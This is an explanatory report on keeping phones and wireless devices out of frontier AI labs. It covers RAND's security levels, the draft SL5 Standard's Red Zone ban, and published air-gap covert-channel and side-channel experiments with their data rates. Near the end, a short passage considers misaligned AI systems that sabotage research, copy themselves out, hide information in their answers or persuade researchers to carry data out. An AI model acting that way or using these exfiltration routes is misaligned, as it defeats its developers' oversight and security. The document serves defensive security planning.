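# Keeping wireless and recording devices out of the rooms where frontier AI models are developed

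## What a device in the room can leak

A few companies develop frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, the most capable of their day. Some security plans for these companies would bar phones, smartwatches, wireless equipment, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing gear from every room where people can access the most valuable models. Governments have long had similar rules for rooms that hold secret material. The best-known US example is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room the government accredits for its most closely held intelligence. AI companies have different things to protect, and their researchers expect to talk freely with colleagues, so it is not obvious how much of the government rule they should adopt.

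### Weights, insights and keys

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the file is an attractive target because a thief gets the product of everything that went into training without paying for it. The computing power alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though the weights themselves may reveal it. The stolen copy then runs without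 the developer's restrictions or monitoring. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has already published.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as an architecture, a training recipe, a way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. These insights let developers get more from the same hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. A stolen weight file gives the thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve several generations of models if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

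The difference in size between model weights and insights probably matters more for device rules than the difference in value. Frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024 (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and RAND expected them to grow, but an insight may fit on a whiteboard. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

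Keys and passwords are smaller still. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long. It can decrypt a copy of the weights or give access to the server that holds them. A leak this small can therefore expose the weights, but only if the thief also gets the encrypted file or reaches the server.

These differences already affect proposed rules. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the choice of building requirements depends on whether a company mainly fears theft of weights and keys, or also fears sabotage, misbehaving AI systems and theft of algorithmic know-how.

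### Five levels of attacker

"SL5" in that title comes from a scale RAND drew up in 2024. Each security level is defined by the kind of attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
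| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The required confidence is lower at the top of the table. A system at SL4 should "likely" stop most routine state operations, while a system meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most of the attacks that level covers. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Nevo likewise wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of capable states. SL5 remains a design target, and RAND's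 *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models.

RAND's SL3 groups employees with organised criminals because defending against either takes a similar investment. But an employee can photograph a screen without a budget or hacking skills, and already has access to the building. RAND's benchmarks call for sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 but do not prohibit devices near the weights until SL4.

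### Capture, bridge and receiver

A phone in the room is a risk because of what it can record, connect to and pick up. A measure that blocks one of these may do nothing about the others.

In the simplest kind of leak, capture, a device records speech, a screen or the sound of typing, and the recording leaves the room with the device or over its wireless link. A phone can photograph a whiteboard in a second, and software that watches for suspicious file transfers will not detect this, because no file on the company's network has moved. Screens are easy targets even without a device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in eight countries in which, in 91 per cent of attempts, friendly hackers obtained sensitive information just by looking. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is ten years old and covered companies in general,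 so it is weak evidence about any AI company, but it suggests that ordinary offices leave a lot of sensitive information in view.

An honest employee can bring a microphone into the room without knowing that someone else is listening through it. RAND cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, who recorded keystrokes with a phone's microphone and, at least in some circumstances, could identify passwords from the sound with high probability. An attacker who infects an employee's personal phone might use the same method to get the password for a work computer. Headphones carry a similar risk. In late 2025 a flaw became public in a Google protocol that runs on top of Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between phones and their accessories. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the flaw allowed strangers to pair with other people's audio devices and eavesdrop.

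A device can also connect an isolated computer to the outside world. Companies and governments isolate their most sensitive systems with an air gap, which means that the protected system has no network connection to outside networks. If a workstation arrives with a Wi-Fi card and nobody removes it before the machine joins the isolated network, the workstation can still connect to a phone's hotspot or the network of the office next door, even if every cable is correctly placed. A careless user might make that connection, or malicious software might switch the card on.

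Accidental links occur even on networks that people take great care to isolate. Many American networks for secret and top secret material run automatic tests for contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication on such networks happened about 300 times a year. The figure comes from one person and is not broken down by cause, so we can't tell from it how many of the links involved a forgotten radio.

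A bridge threatens the weights themselves because it is fast. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary rate for Wi-Fi, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer. The weights can leak this way only if the machine with the Wi-Fi card can read them, and a well-designed system would not let most workstations do so. But in *Security*, a talk on data-centre security, Lisa Thiergart said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' hardware and laptops, a practice Thiergart expected companies to scale back.

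Spies are better known for crossing air gaps with USB devices than with radio. The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks, all suspected to be the work of states, that reached air-gapped networks through USB devices over 15 years. RAND describes USB drives as the typical way to get data out as well. A rule that removed every radio from a room but allowed memory sticks would miss the best-documented route.

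Finally, the device may serve as a receiver. Computers give off radio waves and sound, and their power use varies with the work they are doing. A side channel is an unintentional leak of information through such physical behaviour. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying and suppressing revealing emissions from equipment. Exploiting these emissions is an old practice. RAND recounts how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. A covert channel, by contrast, is deliberate. Malicious software makes the computer send out a hidden signal, and the attacker needs a device nearby to receive it.

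A smartwatch could leak data from a computer that is isolated from networks. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) built an attack in which the computer plays data through its speaker as tones of 18 kilohertz and above, too high for people to notice. The watch on the user's wrist picks up the tones through its microphone, turns them back into data and can forward the result over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile network. The attack is hard to set up because the attacker must already have malicious software on both the computer and the watch, and the computer must have a working speaker.

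Even then, the channel is slow. In one of Guri's settings, each bit lasts 50 milliseconds, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send and a terabyte more than 12,000 years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise conclude that full weights are too large for low-capacity channels in general, but that a key, a diagram or a few lines of code may get through.

Taking away an employee's watch removes one receiver, but the equipment in the room still emits the signal. This matters most for side channels, because the listener may be outside the room. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. Searching employees' pockets doesn't stop that kind of attack. A company instead needs shielding, more distance between its equipment and potential listeners, or equipment that emits less.

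### Four kinds of device

Security rules often use a single phrase, such as "electronic devices", for very different objects. This causes confusion because a measure that works well for a phone may be useless for a conference camera.

Personal devices are the phones, watches, earphones and private laptops that employees and visitors carry. These devices enter and leave every day, and the company has little control over their software. Lockers outside the door and checks at the entrance are the natural response.

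Guards will let in laptops, printers and monitors that are needed for work, even if they have built-in Wi-Fi. The company therefore has to deal with the radio earlier, by buying equipment without one or by taking it out. Switching Wi-Fi off in a settings menu is weaker, because software can switch it on again. An attacker can use a live radio to break into a device as well as to get data out. In 2017 a researcher disclosed a flaw in a family of Broadcom Wi-Fi chips that let an attacker run code on a device without a password or any action by its user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the number of affected phones and other devices in the billions.

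Companies install fixed conference equipment so that people elsewhere can see and hear what happens in a room, and an attacker who takes control of it can do the same. In 2018, researchers showed that control systems and touch panels made by Crestron, then common in hotels and conference rooms, had flaws that could have let attackers turn them into covert monitoring devices. Removing such equipment prevents this, but it also keeps colleagues in other cities from joining meetings in the room, which is a far greater burden than leaving a phone in a locker.

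Planted devices are hidden in a room to spy. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. The carving contained a listening device powered by radio waves beamed at it from outside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952. A written ban would not have kept it out, because people who plant microphones have already decided to break the rules. Only searches and control over what enters the building address planted devices directly. A ban on personal devices may still help a little, because an unexplained transmitter or recorder is easier to spot in a room that should contain none. An employee's own phone, left recording under a table, is both a personal device and a planted one.

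### What to ask of a ban

Assessing any rule of this sort means asking what it stops, how anyone enforces it, and how it burdens the people who work under it.

A ban on devices can only stop leaks that need a device, and many do not. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about employees who say too much at a conference or take a bribe. No detector can find an idea that an engineer remembers. In testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) named hacking and insiders among the ways Chinese companies might acquire American models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware. Toner also discussed distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. This can be done through ordinary customer access, without entering the building.

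The practical benefit of banning devices depends on enforcement. The four kinds of device need different checks, and some checks will obviously miss certain devices. For example, a radio detector will not find a recorder that stores audio without transmitting it.

The experts disagreed most about cost. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential for defending against states. On measures that would slow research and change how colleagues work together, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people who wanted strong security and people who stressed its expense generally agreed that the need was real and that meeting it would be expensive. The two groups differed over whether a particular company's secrets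 are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

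## The SL5 Standard's ban on wireless and collaborative devices

The SL5 Standard contains a specific ban on these devices. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1, a preliminary and non-binding draft, in March 2026 and posted it as a preprint in May. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force's technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but say this does not imply endorsement.

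### Filling in a government form

The ban builds on control SC-15(3) in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires an organisation to disable or remove "collaborative computing devices and applications" from the systems and secure work areas that the organisation specifies. NIST's concern is eavesdropping on conversations, and its example of a secure work area is a SCIF.

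The Aerospace Corporation's *Collaborative Computing Devices and Applications*, a reference page for people who secure spacecraft, leaves both of the control's blanks empty. The control is also part of Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for cloud systems that hold secret information, but myctrl.tools' *Collaborative Computing Devices and Applications* lists no required values for that baseline either. An organisation could therefore presumably comply by removing the equipment from a single conference room.

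Thiergart and colleagues fill the first blank with "all systems and devices" and the second with "Red Zones", their term for the hardened areas from which people and machines can access protected information. Their added guidance bars wireless and collaborative devices from Red Zones, including cameras, microphones and video conferencing. It also requires all equipment to be connected by cable, with its wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled".

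This guidance goes well beyond the NIST control, which covers equipment for working together at a distance and does not mention radios. A wireless mouse would therefore satisfy NIST but not the SL5 Standard. The guidance doesn't mention phones by name, but a phone's radio, camera or microphone would each be enough to exclude it. A voice recorder with no radio is excluded because of its microphone. Read literally, the ban also covers security cameras inside the room and wireless hearing aids. The draft has no exception for medical devices, although government rules for secure rooms have one.

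SC-15(3) does not apply to USB sticks, because they have no radio, camera or microphone. The guidance also doesn't list loudspeakers, although the computer in Guri's experiment used one to send data to a watch. The task force wouldn't necessarily allow either, because Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to also adopt most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

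### RAND's earlier version

The SL5 Standard builds on RAND's 2024 report, which lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Several depend on small devices that someone carries in or leaves behind. In 2008 malicious software entered the US Defense Department from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Attackers posing as night-time cleaners put keyloggers, which record typing, on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. Even a room where everything runs on cables can contain a transmitter, because some USB cables hide a chip for remote control and communication. RAND notes that anyone can buy one for as little as $180.

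RAND asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. It then put each countermeasure at the lowest security level where the attack it addresses became realistic. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, eavesdropping and side channels, so RAND's device rules have less expert agreement behind them than, for example, its password rules.

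| Level | Devices people carry | Parts inside equipment | Data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices | USB ports disabled for unapproved devices | For some types of access, under 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the place that holds the weights | Cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas taken out where feasible; USB ports removed or filled with epoxy | Hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
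| SL5 | As SL4, and nobody works alone | The same parts physically removed or disabled; weekly inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |

At SL3, a company has the option of letting up to 50 people work freely with the weights on an isolated network, provided that no storage or other electronic device enters or leaves the room. At SL4, the device ban applies generally around the weights. RAND was more flexible about the rest of the company's network, suggesting that guests should never bring phones but employees might get exceptions. Thiergart and colleagues instead apply one rule to every part of the protected network.

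### A ban that reaches the offices

The company would develop, train and use its protected models on what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network. This network is air-gapped, but it can use encrypted links to connect several sites, including offices in places such as San Francisco. All of its hardware, and every place where someone can use it, must be in a Red Zone. The ban would therefore affect far more people than one limited to machine rooms, because researchers would have to sit in a room without phones to read protected code or start an experiment, even if the nearest copy of the weights were in another state.

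A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information. It can be in the same building as a Red Zone, so a company could put phone lockers and video-meeting rooms down the corridor. Two Red Zone offices could not hold a video call with each other, even over the encrypted link, because neither may contain a camera or microphone.

The weights sit in Weight Enclaves, which are further isolated within the SL5 Network. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs the models there, and also studies their internal workings there. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Researchers can try out new code more freely in the parts of Red Zones outside the enclaves.

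Most Red Zone offices would therefore hold no weights. Thiergart and colleagues protect these offices because they also want to keep secret any research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people, so a company cannot lock it in an enclave as it can the weights.

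The building rules come largely from the US government's standards for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken barrier with enough soundproofing to stop people outside from listening. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Radio shielding surrounds the area, and special power equipment stops outsiders from learning anything by monitoring the electricity supply. People enter and leave through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, an identity check and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorised person.

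The SL5 Standard replaces government clearances with five private sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level down, needs a SenL-5 holder to escort them throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity.

This seems hard to apply in an ordinary research office. Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group, but everyone who uses the SL5 Network has to sit in a Red Zone. A company would have to clear most of its researchers as custodians or keep a custodian in each office to escort them all day. Clearing so many people would also make the level less selective. A separate clearance for offices that hold no weights would solve the problem, but version 0.1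 does not include one.

### If a phone got in

An employee might walk into a Red Zone office with a phone in a jacket pocket. The vestibule is meant to check who enters and stop a second person from following. The draft does not specify searching pockets or bags, or any equipment for detecting devices. RAND's monthly sweeps might find a phone left behind, but probably not one its owner takes home every evening.

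If the shielding works, a phone inside the room should be unable to reach a mobile network. It can still record a conversation, and its owner can carry the recording out. A colleague may notice someone photographing a screen, but the two-person rule does little about a phone recording in a pocket, so research secrets would have little protection left.

The weights would be much safer, mainly because hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Software cannot raise this limit, which works even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company has in mind.

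In RAND's example for SL4, the yearly allowance is five per cent of a one-terabyte model, which is 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief who secretly used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the model. But RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a copy that keeps only four bits of each weight may work well, and in some designs even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. Under that assumption, the theft would take two years or less.

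By the same arithmetic, RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month looks high for a model of this size. A thief could take 100 gigabytes in two months if no other control stopped them. RAND also requires several people to review everything that leaves the isolated network, and SL5 includes all the SL4 limits. But a fixed limit in gigabytes suits only models above a certain size, so Thiergart and colleagues have good reason not to set a figure.

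The cap also depends on the model being far larger than the output the company needs from it. Companies can reduce that output by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before they leave the enclave. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which somebody then has to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

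The cap cannot protect anything as small as an encryption key, so the SL5 Standard requires the AI chips in an enclave to hold their keys in a secure component that the host computer cannot read.

A phone in the machine room would be more dangerous, because the cap limits only the link out of the enclave, not a cable between the phone and a server inside it. Removing the server's radio prevents a wireless connection, and RAND's epoxy in the USB ports prevents a wired one. If both failed, the AI chips would have to protect the weights. The SL5 Standard calls for chips that decrypt the weights only internally and never give the host computer a readable copy. Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack.

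The phone might also pick up signals from the machines. Systems that process protected models inside an enclave must stand in shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. This cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion across a range that includes the usual Wi-Fi and Bluetooth frequencies. The requirement does not apply to sound, which was the channel Guri used.

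If these measures worked as planned, one smuggled phone would be unlikely to expose the company's weights, but it could easily expose a research secret. The ban therefore matters most in offices, where the other measures offer the least protection. A company worried only about weight theft could reasonably question whether it needs the ban in offices, so far from the machines.

### Unsettled points

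The phrase "physically removed or disabled" is ambiguous. If "physically" applies to both verbs, the company must take out the radio or make it permanently unusable. If it applies only to "removed", an administrator could switch off Wi-Fi in a settings menu and claim to comply. An inspector can open a computer and see that the radio is gone, but has to trust the software when it reports that a radio is switched off. RAND avoided the problem at SL5 by requiring that the parts be physically removed or disabled "rather than disabled by configuration or software". Thiergart and colleagues could adopt that wording without changing anything else.

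It is also uncertain who would catch a company that chose the easier reading. Under the SL5 Standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the Red Zones, whereas a government body certifies SCIFs. RAND did not consider government accreditation necessary for SL5 either, and a private company may have no way to obtain it. But the officer who certifies a building works for the company that wants to start using it, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. RAND's benchmarks offer a partial remedy, under which companies at SL3 and above hire elite outside teams to attack their systems and test the physical security of their buildings. Such a team could try to carry a phone into a Red Zone, which would reveal more than reading the policy.

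The SL5 Standard requires protection against emissions (TEMPEST) in every Red Zone, but the TEMPEST class is also undecided. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also do not list which SCIF rules a company may drop if it fears only the theft of weights and keys. These decisions affect construction, so a company that built now might have to guess and rebuild later.

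The threat model includes misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. Version 0.1 leaves measures specific to this threat to later versions, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with defences against AI. This reasoning is convincing for a system trying to copy itself, because it would face the same air gap and bandwidth cap as a human thief and would have no radio to switch on. Thiergart and colleagues justify the shielded racks partly by the possibility that an advanced model could send signals through electromagnetic emissions.

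The device ban gives less protection against a model sending short messages out of the enclave. A model's answers have to leave the enclave to be useful, and the model could hide information in them or persuade a researcher to take information out. The SL5 Standard requires monitoring for hidden messages, but removing cameras and radios has no effect on this route.

### The case for starting early

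Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 to measures that companies cannot add at short notice, such as buildings, specialised hardware and new security organisations. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They are most concerned about a company close to automating AI research, because its models would be especially valuable to other states. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry will probably reach that stage before it reaches SL5 if it stays on its current path.

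The argument applies to only part of the device ban. A company could put lockers outside its offices and forbid phones within weeks. Replacing or modifying every workstation, printer and monitor that contains a radio would take much longer, and building shielded offices without windows would take longer still. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 conditions within six months of deciding to, not to work under them now. That is possible only if the buildings already exist. Nevo similarly argued for a national programme that would give government and industry the option of SL5. Facility security was one of its five areas.

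An option of this kind still costs money, and the company may never use it. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and a ban on phones and video calls is that kind of measure. A few of their views were extreme, ranging from the opinion that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the opinion that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Anyone who holds either view has little reason to pay for shielded offices. The case for building them depends on the position in between, that extra protection would make a top-priority state operation noticeably harder.

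The text has changed little since March. A web copy, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, is marked as updated on 4 June 2026 but is still version 0.1. Its section on buildings, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same wording for the rule against wireless devices. The team has meanwhile begun to build mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to *Guy*, a MATS profile of one of the draft's authors.

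Mock data centres can test shielding and bandwidth limits, but they will reveal little about whether researchers can work well in a Red Zone office. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes testing this by opening a new office for employees who currently like to work from home and trying out an isolated network there. It argues that a company that waits until security becomes critical will have to force its engineers onto whatever system it can put together quickly, and will lose more productivity as a result.

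## Experiments on getting data across an air gap

Malicious software can turn a computer's radio emissions, sound, light or heat into a covert channel, even if the machine has no radio or network cable. According to *LED-it-GO* (2017), Kuhn and Anderson hid data in the radio emissions of a video cable in 1998. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, who built the smartwatch attack, has since published many such channels, often with colleagues. Computers in these experiments have sent data through the noise of fans and hard drives, the flicker of indicator lights and the heat of processors.

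All of these experiments begin with malicious software already on the isolated computer. They test whether data can get out and do not examine how the attacker got in.

### Radio from cables and memory

A video cable carries a rapidly changing current to the screen, so it acts as a weak radio antenna. Malware can shape the radio signal by changing the picture. According to *ODINI* (2018), Guri and colleagues used this in 2014 to build AirHopper, which sent data to a nearby mobile phone in the FM radio band. *TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, compares 15 earlier channels and reports that AirHopper reached 480 bits per second and 7 metres.

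Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Shandong University in China, reported a far faster version in 2026. Their malware changes the colours of pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. It needs no administrator rights, and it worked with monitors from nine manufacturers and with 15 different cables. The signal passes through walls, so an attacker can receive it outside the room with commercial radio equipment. The top speed was 8.1 megabits per second, almost 17,000 times AirHopper's, and the longest range was 208 metres. According to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026), the researchers measured the two separately, so the speed at 208 metres is probably lower.

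The malware can display a black picture that looks like a monitor on standby, or hide its signal in whatever is on the screen. It stops as soon as someone moves the mouse.

An attacker may not need special radio equipment. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) used off-the-shelf receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio standard common in low-power sensors. The receivers decoded signals from a video cable at distances of up to 87.5 metres, or at rates of up to 21.6 kilobits per second. A sensor hub in a neighbouring building could in principle decode such signals too.

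Memory chips also emit radio waves when a computer writes to them. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) switched these writes on and off to send bits from three desktop computers to a software-defined radio, a receiver that decodes signals mostly in software. At 1,000 bits per second the signal reached 3 metres, with errors in 2 to 4 per cent of the bits. At 100 bits per second it reached 7 metres with no errors. The attack also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that companies often use to contain software they don't trust.

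### Ultrasound, light and a charging cable

In the smartwatch experiment, Guri tested speeds of 5, 20 and 50 bits per second at distances of up to 9 metres. When a laptop's own speakers sent the signal, there were no errors at 5 bits per second at any distance. At 50 bits per second, an eighth of the bits were wrong at 6 metres, and the signal was useless at 8 metres. The watch received the signal best with a clear line to the speaker. The wearer's body could block much of the sound, but typing hardly interfered.

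The error rates Guri reports are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so each test probably sent only about 24 bits. A test with no errors is therefore weak evidence that a longer message would arrive intact.

Light works too, if the attacker has a camera with a view of the computer. In *BRIGHTNESS*, Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2020) encoded data in very slight changes to a screen's brightness while someone was using it, then recovered the data from video. The camera could be a phone camera, a webcam or a local security camera. Keyboard indicator lights can send data faster. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an attack using these lights, CTRL-ALT-LED, reached 3,330 bits per second and a distance of 9 metres.

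Data can also leave an isolated computer through a phone charging from it. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) wrote software that makes the computer start and stop charging the phone, while an app on the phone reads the pattern as bits. Software that watches for USB file transfers can miss this because no file is transferred over USB. The rate was only 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second, and the repeated switching sometimes lit up the phone's screen. In a variant, a Windows laptop sent one bit per second by switching a mouse's light on and off. The same method failed on an Ubuntu desktop with all five accessories the researchers tested.

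| Experiment | Signal | Receiver | Longest distance | Highest rate | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio from a video cable | Mobile phone | 7 m | 480 bit/s | Malware on the computer; a phone that can receive FM |
| RAMBO | Radio from memory chips | Software-defined radio | 7 m | 1,000 bit/s (at 3 m) | Malware on the computer |
| TrojPix | Radio from a video cable | Commercial radio equipment | 208 m | 8.1 Mbit/s | Ordinary user-level malware; a connected screen |
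| SmartAttack | Ultrasound | Smartwatch | 9 m | 50 bit/s | Malware on computer and watch; a speaker |
| CTRL-ALT-LED | Keyboard lights | Camera or light sensor | 9 m | 3,330 bit/s | Malware on the computer; a clear view |
| SPECTER | Phone charging | The phone itself | Length of the cable | 0.25 bit/s | Malware with administrator rights; an app on the phone or a view of its screen |

### How long a theft would take

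Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, the table's top speed for memory chips, transferring them takes about 254 years. At the same speed, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second. A working wireless link of 1 gigabit per second would transfer the weights in about 2.2 hours.

The table below applies the same division to other routes. It includes one megabyte of plain text, roughly 500 pages of notes or code. The times assume continuous sending at the highest rate, with no data resent because of errors.

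| Route | 256-bit key | 1 megabyte of notes or code | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging, 0.25 bit/s | 17 minutes | 1 year | 1 million years |
| Smartwatch, 50 bit/s | 5 seconds | 1.9 days | 5,070 years |
| Memory chips, 1,000 bit/s | 0.26 seconds | 2.2 hours | 254 years |
| Keyboard lights, 3,330 bit/s | 0.08 seconds | 40 minutes | 76 years |
| Video cable, 8.1 Mbit/s | Under a millisecond | 1 second | 11.4 days |
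| Wireless link, 1 Gbit/s | Under a millisecond | Under a hundredth of a second | 2.2 hours |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that weights are too large for low-capacity channels. That is still true, but a video cable is no longer a low-capacity channel. The fastest earlier channel in Zhang and colleagues' comparison would have needed about ten months to send a terabyte, at a range of 3 metres. Their own video-cable channel would need less than two weeks of continuous transmission. The malware stops when someone uses the computer, so if the screen were idle for 14 hours a day, the transfer would take about 20 days. If the useful part of the model is only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises companies to assume, it would take two nights.

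The thief would also need a computer with both a screen and access to the weights, and the servers that can read them usually have no monitor. A bandwidth cap like the one in the SL5 Standard would slow any attempt to copy the weights to a workstation first. A company that keeps weights on its researchers' own machines, which Thiergart said still happens, has neither protection.

Notes and code are much more exposed, because researchers read and write them at their desks. An infected workstation could send a megabyte of them through its video cable in a second, or from its memory chips in a couple of hours. A smartwatch is too slow for most documents and a charging phone is too slow for any, but both could still carry a password or a key. Guri calculates that even 100 bits per second, the slowest speed in the memory experiment, is enough to send everything a person types as they type it.

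### Leaks that need no malware

Side channels require less preparation, because the attacker only records what the equipment already gives off. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, whose 2023 paper RAND cites, trained a model to recognise a laptop's keys by their sound. It identified 95 per cent of keystrokes from a recording on a nearby phone and 93 per cent from a recording made over Zoom. If errors are independent, an attacker with 95 per cent accuracy would get a whole 12-character password right about 54 per cent of the time. To train such a model, the attacker first needs examples of the keyboard's sound.

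The Zoom result is a reason to worry about conference microphones as well as phones, since someone on the other end of a call could record the typing. This is mainly a danger in offices, because few people type passwords in a machine room.

Video cables can leak a screen's picture as radio emissions even without malware. In a post also called *TrojPix*, the hobbyist site RTL-SDR.com says that simple tools and a software-defined radio make it easy to recover the picture from a distance. A recognisable picture may still be too blurred to read code from. Eavesdropping on radio emissions has also become harder. Hackaday's *Reviving TEMPEST Attacks With An Injected Signal* (2026) explains that old high-voltage tube displays gave off much more radio noise than modern electronics.

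Hackaday also describes InjectEave, which gets around this problem. Researchers aimed a radio signal at a device, where it mixed with the device's internal signals and radiated out again. They recovered sound from wired headphones, wireless headphones and a cordless landline phone. The technique worked through walls and reached 30 metres with an amplifier. When the researchers turned the radio signal off, they detected no significant emissions.

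Like the Soviet carving in the Moscow embassy, InjectEave depends on a radio beam from outside. Somebody had to get the carving into the building, but InjectEave uses the victim's own headphones as the listening device. Switching from Bluetooth to wired headphones would not prevent this attack.

AI chips also leak information through their radio emissions. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose emissions vary in strength as they work through a model's layers. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues described a way to work out a model's architecture from these variations. On five high-end consumer GPUs, their system identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and the settings of each layer with 94.0 per cent. It worked from up to 6 metres away and through walls, with an antenna small enough to hide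 in a backpack. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a maintenance worker and walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office.

A thief needs a model's architecture to run its stolen weights, but the weights are much harder to steal through emissions. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board, while it ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, typically using 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. A one-terabyte model that uses one byte per weight has about 3.5 billion times as many weights.

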